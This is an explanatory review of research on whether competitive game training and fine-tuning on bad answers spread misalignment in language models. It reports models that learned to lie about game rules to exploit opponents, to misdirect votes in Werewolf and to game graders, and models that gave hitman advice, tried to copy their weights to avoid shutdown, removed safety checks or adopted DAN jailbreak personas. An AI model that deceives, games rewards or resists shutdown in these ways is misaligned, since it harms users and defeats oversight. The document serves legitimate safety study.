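Another of their games, Trust-and-Split, includes conversation. Two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player then sends a message and claims some number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims.

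The pair does best when both reveal their hands and the coins go to whoever values them more. That yields 100 points per round, an average of 50 per player. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. Models trained on their own scores averaged 27.5 with copies of themselves, and models trained on the summed scores averaged 49.9. But the cooperative models were easy to exploit. When Piche and colleagues paired them with the selfish models, the cooperative models averaged 17.5 points and the selfish ones 50.6.

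The selfish models reported their hands truthfully to each other and then claimed every coin. Lying would have gained them nothing, because a copy that always claims ten coins does so regardless of the message it receives.

The language changed when the opponent was a fixed model that could be persuaded to give up its coins. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximize its own score against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit its opponent, sometimes by misstating the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beats rock and that its opponent should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. If both players claimed all ten coins, the small model would score 5 points and its opponent 50. If the lie persuaded the opponent to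 claim nothing, the small model would score 10 and its opponent 0. Because the reward ignored the opponent's score, it reinforced a lie that gained the small model 5 points and lost its opponent 50.

A similar run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, gave the same pattern, although Piche and colleagues could afford only one. These runs partly separate the effect of reward from that of language. With the same game and the same kind of reward, one model learned to play greedily but honestly, and another learned to play greedily and deceptively. A third learned honest cooperation from summed rewards. Piche and colleagues measured behaviour only within the games. Asking all three models the usual misalignment questions would partly supply the missing experiment, although none of their rewards is zero-sum.

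They also tested an algorithm, Advantage Alignment, that sometimes does reinforce an opponent's loss. It replaces the learner's advantage on turn t with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ,

where A¹ is the learner's advantage, A² is the opponent's, and the sum runs over earlier turns k. The discount γ, slightly below one, gives recent turns more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose that βγ = 1 and the learner makes an offer with an advantage of +1 for itself and +2 for its opponent. If the learner's earlier advantages sum to +2, the offer gets a weight of 1 + 4 = 5. If they sum to −2, it gets 1 − 4 = −3, and training discourages the same generous offer.

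Most models trained this way learned to cooperate with cooperative partners, punish greedy ones and then return to cooperation. In Trust-and-Split they averaged 41.6 points with copies of themselves and lost narrowly to selfish models, scoring 26.2 points to 30.0. A selfish learner trained against a fixed copy of one of these models also learned to cooperate. The method isn't fully reliable, since two of eight runs ended in constant greed. But the results show that reinforcing harm to an opponent can lead to limited retaliation, depending on when the harm earns credit. For the reward hypothesis to hold, something more general would have to spread, such as a tendency to harm people who have done nothing to provoke it.

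### The names of the moves

Models also react to a game's wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with prompts but no training. They changed the presentation step by step. One step doubled every payoff and added one point, so that 0, 1, 3 and 5 became 1, 3, 7 and 11. The last step replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the average share of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

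| Presentation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, original payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral labels as well | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Changing the labels had a far bigger effect than rescaling the payoffs for the three larger models, but not for Llama-3-8B. Its cooperation rate rose by 49 percentage points when the payoffs changed and fell by 28 when the labels did, although its results varied a lot between runs.

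The comparison is limited evidence against the importance of payoffs, because doubling every payoff and adding one leaves the strategic problem the same. A player that understood its incentives perfectly would ignore the change. The result shows that these models responded to words that should have made no difference, but it doesn't test how they would respond to a real change in incentives, such as moving from λ = 0 to λ = −1.

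Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for the effect inside Llama-3-8B by converting the activity at each layer into a provisional choice between the two moves. With the usual labels, the model favoured defection for most of its 32 layers. The probability of cooperation rose to about 95% near the end, then fell to 39% at the final layer. With neutral labels, this late rise did not occur. In another test, which used randomly generated social dilemmas and neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds.

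These models were only prompted, so the experiment doesn't show what models would learn from training on either set of labels. It does show that labels can change a model's initial habits, and the effect of RL depends on those habits. A study of zero-sum rewards should therefore use the same move names across payoffs. Piche and colleagues used A and B throughout, so the drift in their experiment can't be a response to the word "Defect".

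### What an audience selects

Advertising and political campaigning, where competitors try to win over a third party, leave much more room for elaborate deception than bargaining over coins does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three such tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

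For each item, the model wrote two messages, each after private reasoning. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personal profiles, commented on the messages and chose between them. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model trained on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning behind it. RFT discarded the losing message, as in the filtered training on Deal or No Deal. A second method, text feedback (TFB), also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

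El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task. The audience chose between messages from the trained and untrained models, and GPT-4o checked each message against its source for problems such as false product claims or disinformation. For sales and elections, the summary figures in *Moloch's Bargain* combine gains and harms from different training runs, so the table below pairs results from the same run. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of comparisons.

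| Task, model and method | Gain over 50% | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, RFT | 6.26 points | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, TFB | 5.93 points | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen, RFT | 0.08 points | False product claims | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama, TFB | 4.87 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen, RFT | 2.41 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
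| Social media, Qwen, TFB | 7.51 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, TFB | 2.43 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report that problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem they examined, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. The problems also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The largest relative increase, 188.6%, was in disinformation from Qwen on social media. Many of the other changes were small in absolute terms. For example, if Llama wrote one pitch per product, the number of pitches with false claims rose from about 23 to about 27 under TFB.

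The falsehoods in the published examples are mostly embellishments. A pitch for a watch case called it silicone when the product description didn't name a material. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths when the source article said at least 78. Both claims would mislead readers but don't seem meant to hurt them.

It is harder to show that rivalry caused the increase. Both competing messages came from the same model, and training on the winner is SFT on text that an audience liked. An audience that rated each message separately might have chosen much the same text. False claims also didn't consistently rise with competitive success. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales under RFT, yet its false product claims rose by more than half. Llama won more readers on social media while its disinformation fell. Training on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from fine-tuning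 a model on its own writing.

The study supports the more limited claim that selecting text for its appeal often makes it less accurate. Some of that appeal extends to human participants, who preferred sales pitches from the TFB-trained version of Llama in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

*Moloch's Bargain* calls its results emergent misalignment, but its problem rates all come from new products, candidates and news stories within the tasks the models trained on, so they don't measure whether the models' answers to unrelated prompts changed.

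### Games with bluffs and games with speeches

A zero-sum game doesn't need persuasion or conversation. SPIRAL's self-play used two-player text games such as Kuhn Poker. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li et al., 2026) cites SPIRAL as evidence that self-play can improve reasoning. In Kuhn Poker, three cards are in play, each player gets one, and the only decisions are whether to bet and whether to match a bet. A player with the lowest card can bluff by betting, but it makes no false statement to its opponent. Any description of the bluff would have to be in the player's private reasoning. If the transcript hypothesis is right, such games should spread less deception than games in which players must talk their way out of suspicion.

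In social deduction games, players compete largely by talking. In Werewolf, for instance, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others have to identify them through discussion and vote them out. One team's win is the other's loss, but this zero-sum payoff can reward either lying or honesty, depending on a player's role. A hidden player usually has to mislead the group to win, while the majority benefits from sharing accurate information.

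In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded models of 4 to 14 billion parameters only for winning. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38, on a scale where 1 means that the model's side always won. In Avalon, in which hidden traitors try to sabotage a series of missions, it rose only from about 0.23 to 0.39. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to how little a final win or loss shows about which remarks, guesses or votes mattered.

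Zhang and colleagues had more success when they rewarded a particular effect on other players. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and shares in its victory. They let a model playing the Minion choose an innocent player to blame, then rewarded it when others voted for that player and spared the Werewolf. Success on this measure rose for all five models, by 2.1% for the weakest and 28.7% for the strongest. The Werewolf team's win rate rose by 48.0% with the strongest model. This reward directly encourages misdirection, but it depends on how the other players vote, so it doesn't distinguish an outright false accusation from a vague hint.

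Competitive training also led a model to say less in one hostile role. In Avalon, the Assassin can still win after its team has lost the missions if it correctly identifies a player called Merlin. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only in this role and rewarded it only for winning, it improved steadily while its messages became much shorter. It often just agreed with the group during discussions and focused on the final guess. Its transcripts would contain few deceptive statements, even though saying little helped it hide.

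He and colleagues obtained larger gains from win-or-loss rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B first with SFT on games won by stronger models, then with GRPO on Werewolf and two other social deduction games, mostly against Google's Gemma-3-27B. Its win rate rose from 33.3% before training to 56.7% after SFT and 81.1% after RL. On three similar games that it hadn't trained on, the rates at the same stages were 38.6%, 39.7% and 54.4%, although a repeat of the RL run ended at only 38.1%. RL may have worked better here than it did for Zhang and colleagues partly because SFT had given the model winning strategies to reinforce. SFT also means that the model copied another model's deceptive speeches before it received any reward.

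He and colleagues also report results for the two sides separately across all six games. Qwen3.8-27B is an opponent the model never played in training.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
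| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

RL made the model better at finding hidden players against both opponents. It also made the model much better at staying hidden from Gemma-3-27B, but not from Qwen3.8-27B. The skills that carried over to a new opponent were therefore mainly those the honest majority uses. This suggests that some of the deception the model learned exploited Gemma's weaknesses, much like the false claims about scissors.

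The changes in language fit this pattern. He and colleagues found that trained models shared private information more openly, checked claims against public evidence and coordinated their votes. With longer training, their messages became formulaic. In tournaments covering a wider range of competitive games, the model improved at hidden-role games but not significantly at bluffing games. So even a zero-sum reward can reinforce openness if the model spends enough time in roles where openness helps it win.

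He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. They calculated advantages separately for each team, which keeps one side's easier position from adding noise to the updates.

### Evidence from outside the games

Most of these studies measured success at the game or harms in the trained task. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models inferred hidden roles, influenced votes and won, and asked people to rate the play for strategy, persuasiveness and social usefulness. Those ratings concern behaviour in the game, so they don't show whether a model would give honest advice about, for example, a loan.

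He and colleagues went further and tested their trained models on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to conceal negative information, to find out whether deception or restraint learned in the games carries over to assistant work. This comes closest to a test of emergent misalignment, but it covers only one form of dishonesty, in situations that already encourage it. It wouldn't detect hostility towards humans, or a suggestion to rob a bank in reply to an innocent question about money.

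It also couldn't separate the two hypotheses by itself. If a model concealed more after this training, the cause might be the win-or-loss reward, the deceptive speeches it copied during SFT, or those it wrote during RL.

The other trained models were not tested for general misalignment, so we don't know whether they became broadly misaligned. The selfish negotiators' game scores don't show whether they still answer everyday questions as they did before training or have become more callous.

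## How supervised fine-tuning on bad answers spreads

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) involves no opponent and no score, so any misalignment it causes must come from the text the model learned to reproduce. Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from SFT experiments.

### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users never ask for insecure code, and the answers never warn them about it. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after this training. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions that had nothing to do with code, compared with 0% for the original model. When one user complained about her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested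 hiring a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers reached 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

The 20% figure comes from the eight standard questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose these questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how often the model misbehaves in general.

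Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on secure code, and it didn't become misaligned. The cause therefore wasn't fine-tuning in general, or a diet of Python. (In another control, the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, which tests the effect of the request.)

Other teams have repeated the comparison with mixed results. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, making one version of each with secure code and another with insecure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the other. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, met this criterion in both of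 their training runs. Three others met it in one run.

The test asked models to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the insecure version wrote that the speaker would track the person down with a gun.

Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. Deception increased the most, by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on their general alignment test. They suggest that handing over flawed code without saying so may be closer to deceit than to other kinds of bad behaviour. If so, the original experiment resembles a deceptive game more than it seems to.

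The misalignment also appeared only after the models had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had gained 93% of its skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps but showed no significant misalignment yet. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint, though in one run the model had learned only 75%. A short experiment with a bluffing game could therefore miss misalignment that would appear in a longer one.

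### Bad advice

Insecure code is an unusual kind of bad answer, so Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary bad advice would have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones contained more technical detail.

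Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. The wrong-answer sets all produced similar levels of broad misalignment, higher than insecure code did, while the correct answers produced none. They attribute the similarity to the shared method of writing the data, so the stronger effect of advice compared with code may have little to do with the subjects themselves.

Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The grading may explain part of the difference, because the grader classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Even so, falsehoods don't need to look outrageous to cause misalignment, which matters for games, where a successful lie has to be believable.

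Bad answers must do more than wear away a model's safety training, because they also cause broad misalignment in a model that has none. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which was trained to answer every request and had no safety training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment measure, mostly because of a few narrow faults, such as recommending suicide to people who had asked for help with a problem. After training on wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary model did.

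Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more, which they interpret as a sign of erosion. But a model that starts with a higher score can also lose more points, and they acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

### How much bad text it takes

Competitive transcripts would rarely consist entirely of lies, so the proportion of lies matters. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. For health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. For code, it appeared only at 75% and was still mild.

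These thresholds depend on the test as much as on the data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary, helpful chat. With up to 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they added an instruction to put the answer in a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

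The same pattern appeared with recipes. The training set contained one poisonous fish dish for every four harmless dishes without fish. After training, GPT-4o behaved well on the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model that learned to deceive in one game among many honest tasks might likewise pass the usual test and misbehave when a conversation looks like the game. To check for this, researchers would need to ask questions unrelated to the game in both an ordinary format and a game-like one.

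Later training on good answers has also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on secure code, which almost eliminated the misalignment within 35 small steps. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat, but could still bring the misalignment back with cues from the code data.

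### The persona account

A model trained to give bad advice about brakes can also start recommending bank robbery. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because the model learns to play a character. During pretraining, a model reads text by and about many kinds of people, including criminals, trolls and sarcastic bystanders, and learns to imitate them. If it is then trained on bad advice, it can lower the loss effectively by becoming more like a character who gives bad advice. On this account, the model also takes on that character's views about other subjects, such as money, women and world domination.

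A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model's answers are a blend of two characters, a helpful expert H and a malicious adviser M, and that the adviser has the weight w:

p(y | x) = (1 − w) p_H(y | x) + w p_M(y | x).

SFT raises log p(y | x). The derivative with respect to the adviser's log-odds, log(w/(1 − w)), is

w p_M(y | x)/p(y | x) − w.

The first term is the probability that the adviser wrote the answer, and the second is the adviser's initial weight, w. Suppose w is 0.01, and the expert would give a certain dangerous answer 0.1% of the time and the adviser 8% of the time. The derivative is then about 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44, a strong push towards the adviser on every topic. By contrast, if a decent poker player and a malicious one would both bluff 30% of the time with the same hand, the derivative for a bluff is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. A jeer at the opponent would give a positive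 push if the malicious player were more likely to write it.

A weighted mix of two characters may be too simple a description of real models. But if the persona account is roughly right, the amount of falsehood in a transcript matters less than how strongly the text suggests a bad character. The transcript hypothesis would then be narrower than the claim that the effects of training on any false statement spread.

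### Finding the toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. As a model reads or writes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these activations as a sum of a few recognisable parts. For the activations h in the middle layer,

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ measures how active that direction is at the current token. The autoencoder had about 2.1 million directions and used 64 of them for each token. It learned the directions from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, before any bad-advice training.

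They then ran the misalignment questions through the original model and the fine-tuned ones, averaged each fᵢ over the text, and subtracted the original model's average from each fine-tuned model's. They ranked the directions by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000 as candidates. An increase alone doesn't show that a direction affects behaviour.

To test for an effect, they steered the model, which means adding a multiple of one direction to its activations at every token:

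h′ = h + α dᵢ.

A positive α makes the model act as if the feature were more active, and a negative α does the reverse. The researchers limited α so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten directions that controlled misalignment best.

The most powerful feature, number 10 in the ranking, activated most strongly on pretraining passages that were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat data, it activated on prompts that assign a model a role to get around its safeguards. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain without any fine-tuning, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. In their main experiments, the change in this feature alone was enough to separate every misaligned model from every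 aligned one.

Several of the other nine features had to do with sarcasm, including one that responded to long passages of satirical bad advice.

The steering results are good evidence that these features can cause misaligned answers and that the fine-tuned models depend on them to some extent. They don't show that fine-tuning works only by strengthening the toxic persona. Steering GPT-4o towards that persona made it recommend more crimes but didn't make it less factually accurate, whereas the models trained on bad advice recommended more crimes and were also less accurate. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of behaviour in any fine-tuned model. Obvious errors tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtle errors tended to activate a feature associated with understatement, so different kinds of bad text seem to activate different mixtures of personas.

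The method could also easily have missed a feature for quiet dishonesty, because Wang and colleagues selected features for their effect on malicious and illegal answers. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on their tests, for example by skipping a test or writing in the expected result. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment measure, but it more often claimed to have found answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal. When they compared activations again, they found a dishonesty feature, which responds to one character lying to another. Steering towards it increased the false claims about tools, while steering towards the toxic persona didn't.

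A bluffing game might therefore strengthen the lying feature and leave the toxic one alone.

### From wrong answers to lies

A wrong answer is a lie only if the model believes something else. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two tests that compare what a model says with what it appears to believe. In MASK, researchers ask the model a plain question to find out what it believes, then put the model in a situation that rewards saying something else. For example, a model that knows a product is under investigation for harmful substances has to answer customers who ask whether the product is safe. DeceptionBench also compares the model's written reasoning with its final answer.

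Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics and wrong medical advice. On the part of MASK that asks for facts, the model's honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. It was 38.0 after wrong medical advice and 55.1 after correct advice. In one comparison, however, wrong mathematics improved honesty on requests for disinformation.

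The results on DeceptionBench were weaker. The table gives the overall rate of deception, which was 26.94% before any fine-tuning.

| Training data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.67% | 31.61% | 26.79% |
| Mathematics | 24.00% | 24.29% | 31.07% |
| Medical advice | 22.16% | 29.38% | 34.46% |

Fine-tuning on severely wrong medical advice raised the deception rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with the model before fine-tuning. The difference from a model fine-tuned on correct advice was larger, at 12.3 points, because correct advice lowered the rate. Fine-tuning on severely insecure code barely changed the rate. Some categories in the test seem to contain only about 16 cases, so one answer can change a category's rate by about 6 points.

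Small amounts of bad data also gave uneven results. When Hu and colleagues added 1% bad medical advice to an ordinary training set, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty on MASK's factual questions fell by 25% from its level before fine-tuning, while Llama's fell by 8%. Compared with training on no bad advice, Llama deceived less on DeceptionBench with 5% bad advice, more with 30%, and only slightly more with 50%.

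These experiments show that training on false text can make a model more willing to contradict its own beliefs, at least in models of this size, but they don't support a precise estimate of how much more willing.

### Cheating without lying

A player can also win a game by exploiting the rules without saying anything false. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues studied examples of a similar behavior called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Their dataset has 1,073 short dialogues across 35 harmless tasks, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. The user explains how they will score the result, perhaps by counting polite phrases, and the assistant produces poor work that scores well. A grader based on GPT-4o removed dialogues in which the assistant was harmful or dishonest.

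After supervised fine-tuning on these dialogues, GPT-4.1 exploited new scoring rules and preferred graders who would overlook bad work. When playing chess through a computer terminal, it tried to hack the game 94% of the time, although it was bad at hacking. It also wrote fantasies about dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to copy itself to avoid being shut down.

The model that Taylor and colleagues trained generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice, though it was more likely to try to copy its weights. They also found no broad misalignment when they trained on the programming tasks alone. Wang and colleagues likewise measured 0% misalignment after training GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests.

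The result is hard to explain if the transcript hypothesis covers only lies and threats. The filter may have missed a few dishonest replies, but what the dialogues mainly shared was an assistant that ignored what the user wanted and pursued the score. The polite player who discards the tools its opponent needs behaves in much the same way. The result also gives little support to the reward hypothesis, because the model only read about scores and copied answers that exploited them.

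### Does game talk resemble advice?

A bluff differs from a piece of financial advice both in subject and in what the speaker is doing. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated these differences in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one) to make 12 training sets of about 4,100 bad answers each. In the medical advice set, a user who feels well asks about stopping an antidepressant, and the assistant encourages them to just stop. In the financial summary set, the assistant summarises a warning against holding too much of one company's stock as a recommendation to do so.

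They fine-tuned a model on each set and tested it on all 12. Misalignment was usually highest when the test involved the same task as the training, and changing the domain made less difference. A model trained to give bad tutoring in medicine would therefore tend to be worse at tutoring people in finance than at summarising medical texts. Training on bad advice also led to a lot of bad tutoring, and vice versa, possibly because both tasks involve telling the user directly what to do.

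Some prompts leave more room for a harmful answer than others. For example, it is easier to give harmful advice about a risky investment than to write a harmful summary of a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had another model rate how much room 240 further prompts left for harm, and misalignment was more common on prompts with higher ratings. They balanced the ratings across the four tasks, so this effect doesn't easily explain the difference in misalignment between tasks.

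The same pattern appeared in experiments with an artificial language, which allowed exact control over the similarity of tasks and domains. The effects of fine-tuning spread to unfamiliar domains when the task stayed the same, but much less to unfamiliar tasks, even in similar domains. They also spread further for tasks the model had already learned well, though that comparison covered only six tasks.

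None of these tasks is a game, so applying the result to competitive training is an extrapolation. If transfer depends on how similar the tasks are, learning to place false bids in Liar's Poker, which are short moves in a fixed format, should have little effect on a model's advice about debt. Games of persuasion should damage a model's advice more, even with the same zero-sum reward, because deception in them is closer to bad advice. The small Qwen model that misstated the rules to talk its opponent out of coins was telling someone what to do for false reasons. Werewolf players who urge the group to vote out an innocent player do the same.

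### Ordinary human mistakes

Almost all the bad answers so far came from a language model asked to write them. Wang and colleagues also tried mistakes people had made naturally. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from public software, low-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and flawed questions and answers on a range of topics. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers but were also becoming incoherent. Once the researchers excluded versions that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every human data set.

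The remaining misalignment looked different from emergent misalignment. Good human data produced nearly as much of it as bad human data, and neither activated the toxic persona feature much. One model trained on harmless Python functions advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to ask politely, then put up a sign, then urinate on the lawn. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, both incoherence and misalignment fell, which suggests that unfamiliar, off-policy text was part of the problem.

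This suggests that only some kinds of wrong text cause broad misalignment. A student who makes an algebra mistake isn't trying to hurt anyone, and the mistakes of thousands of different people don't reflect a single malicious character. In the toy calculation, the expert and the adviser would be about equally likely to make such errors, so training on the errors would barely change the balance between the two.

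The test had weaknesses. Many of the flawed questions and answers were bad for reasons such as referring to a missing graph, and a vulnerable function may look like normal code without its surrounding program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more clearly malicious human text could still cause emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report a result that seems to conflict with the previous one. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets of answers produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. Since good answers had the effect too, much of it must come from something other than error, perhaps the blunt style of forum posts or text that was unfamiliar to the model. Only the difference between the two sets can reflect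 the quality of the answers, and even that may include the effect of rudeness, since people also downvote answers for their tone.

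## How reinforcement learning on bad answers spreads

Some of the misalignment that SFT causes may come from training on unfamiliar text. RL avoids this problem because the model writes every answer itself, but it adds a reward. The experiments on RL with bad answers have no opponent, but they show whether a reward can spread misalignment and how much that depends on what is rewarded.

### A grader that prefers wrong answers

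Wang and colleagues started with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a helpful-only version of it. The helpful-only version still refused some requests, but users could often get round its refusals more easily. Both models had a misalignment score of 0% on the researchers' 44 test questions.

They then trained separate copies of the model in four areas: code, health, law and car maintenance. The training set had 6,000 prompts and no example answers. Another OpenAI model, o1, scored each answer. They instructed o1 to score insecure code or inaccurate advice higher in some runs, and secure code or accurate advice higher in others. If RL alone caused misalignment, both kinds of run would produce it.

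Long training on wrong answers also made the models less coherent, so the results depend on which point in training the researchers reported. They saved copies throughout each run and reported results for the last one that was coherent enough. They allowed at most 5% of its answers to be garbled or off-topic, and at most 15% to be unusable, counting refusals and absurd answers as well. For the runs that rewarded good answers, they chose a copy from shortly after the reward stopped rising.

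Models rewarded for good answers never became misaligned. Those rewarded for bad answers became more misaligned during training, and the misalignment became significant in many of the areas. The helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary ones. The ordinary o3-mini showed no misalignment in the run that rewarded wrong health advice, but it never earned a high reward or learned to give such advice, so this result isn't evidence that training on it is harmless.

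Reinforcement learning needed many more training steps than supervised fine-tuning to produce misalignment, probably because the model first had to come up with the bad answers itself.

### Characters in the reasoning

Before RL on bad answers, o3-mini's written reasoning often included a reminder that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, the reasoning sometimes referred to a different character instead, such as an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that people use in prompts to get round a model's safeguards.

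In one example, the helpful-only model, which had learned to write insecure code, answered a question about women and men. It proposed a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning and described men as built for dominance in its answer. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the same model considered playing DAN so that it could suggest theft and scams. A grader found that models trained to give incorrect advice mentioned such personas on substantially more prompts than models trained to give correct advice.

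The model was rewarded for inaccuracy or insecure code, and it adopted the character on its own. This supports the persona account but isn't conclusive, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its answer.

### How much the score had to specify

Wang and colleagues infer from these results that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it. In earlier SFT experiments, the bad answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, so thousands of detailed examples could have carried the bad intent of those instructions into the new model. In RL, the training signal was only a score, but the training still caused broad misalignment.

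Each reward carried little information, but because the grader had read the answers, it consistently selected bad text, and each update reinforced whole paragraphs of bad advice. The total selection could also be considerable. If a model wrote eight answers to each prompt and the grader picked the worst, each choice would carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Over 6,000 prompts, that would be up to 18,000 bits, with every choice favouring the same kind of text.

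The experiment therefore doesn't test a reward that ignores the model's wording, such as the reward for winning at Liar's Poker.

The toy model of a helpful expert H and a malicious adviser M can show the difference. Let w again be the adviser's weight, and let R_H and R_M be the average rewards that the two characters earn. The model's expected reward is

J = (1 − w) R_H + w R_M.

Its derivative with respect to the adviser's log-odds is

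w(1 − w)(R_M − R_H).

Suppose the grader prefers wrong answers, so that the adviser earns 0.9 on average and the expert 0.1. With a starting weight of w = 0.01, the derivative is about 0.008. In the earlier SFT example, a single dangerous answer gave a derivative of about 0.44 at the same weight. This difference shows why RL can be slow to strengthen a character that the model rarely plays, though the ratio doesn't predict the relative speeds of RL and SFT, because their learning rates may differ.

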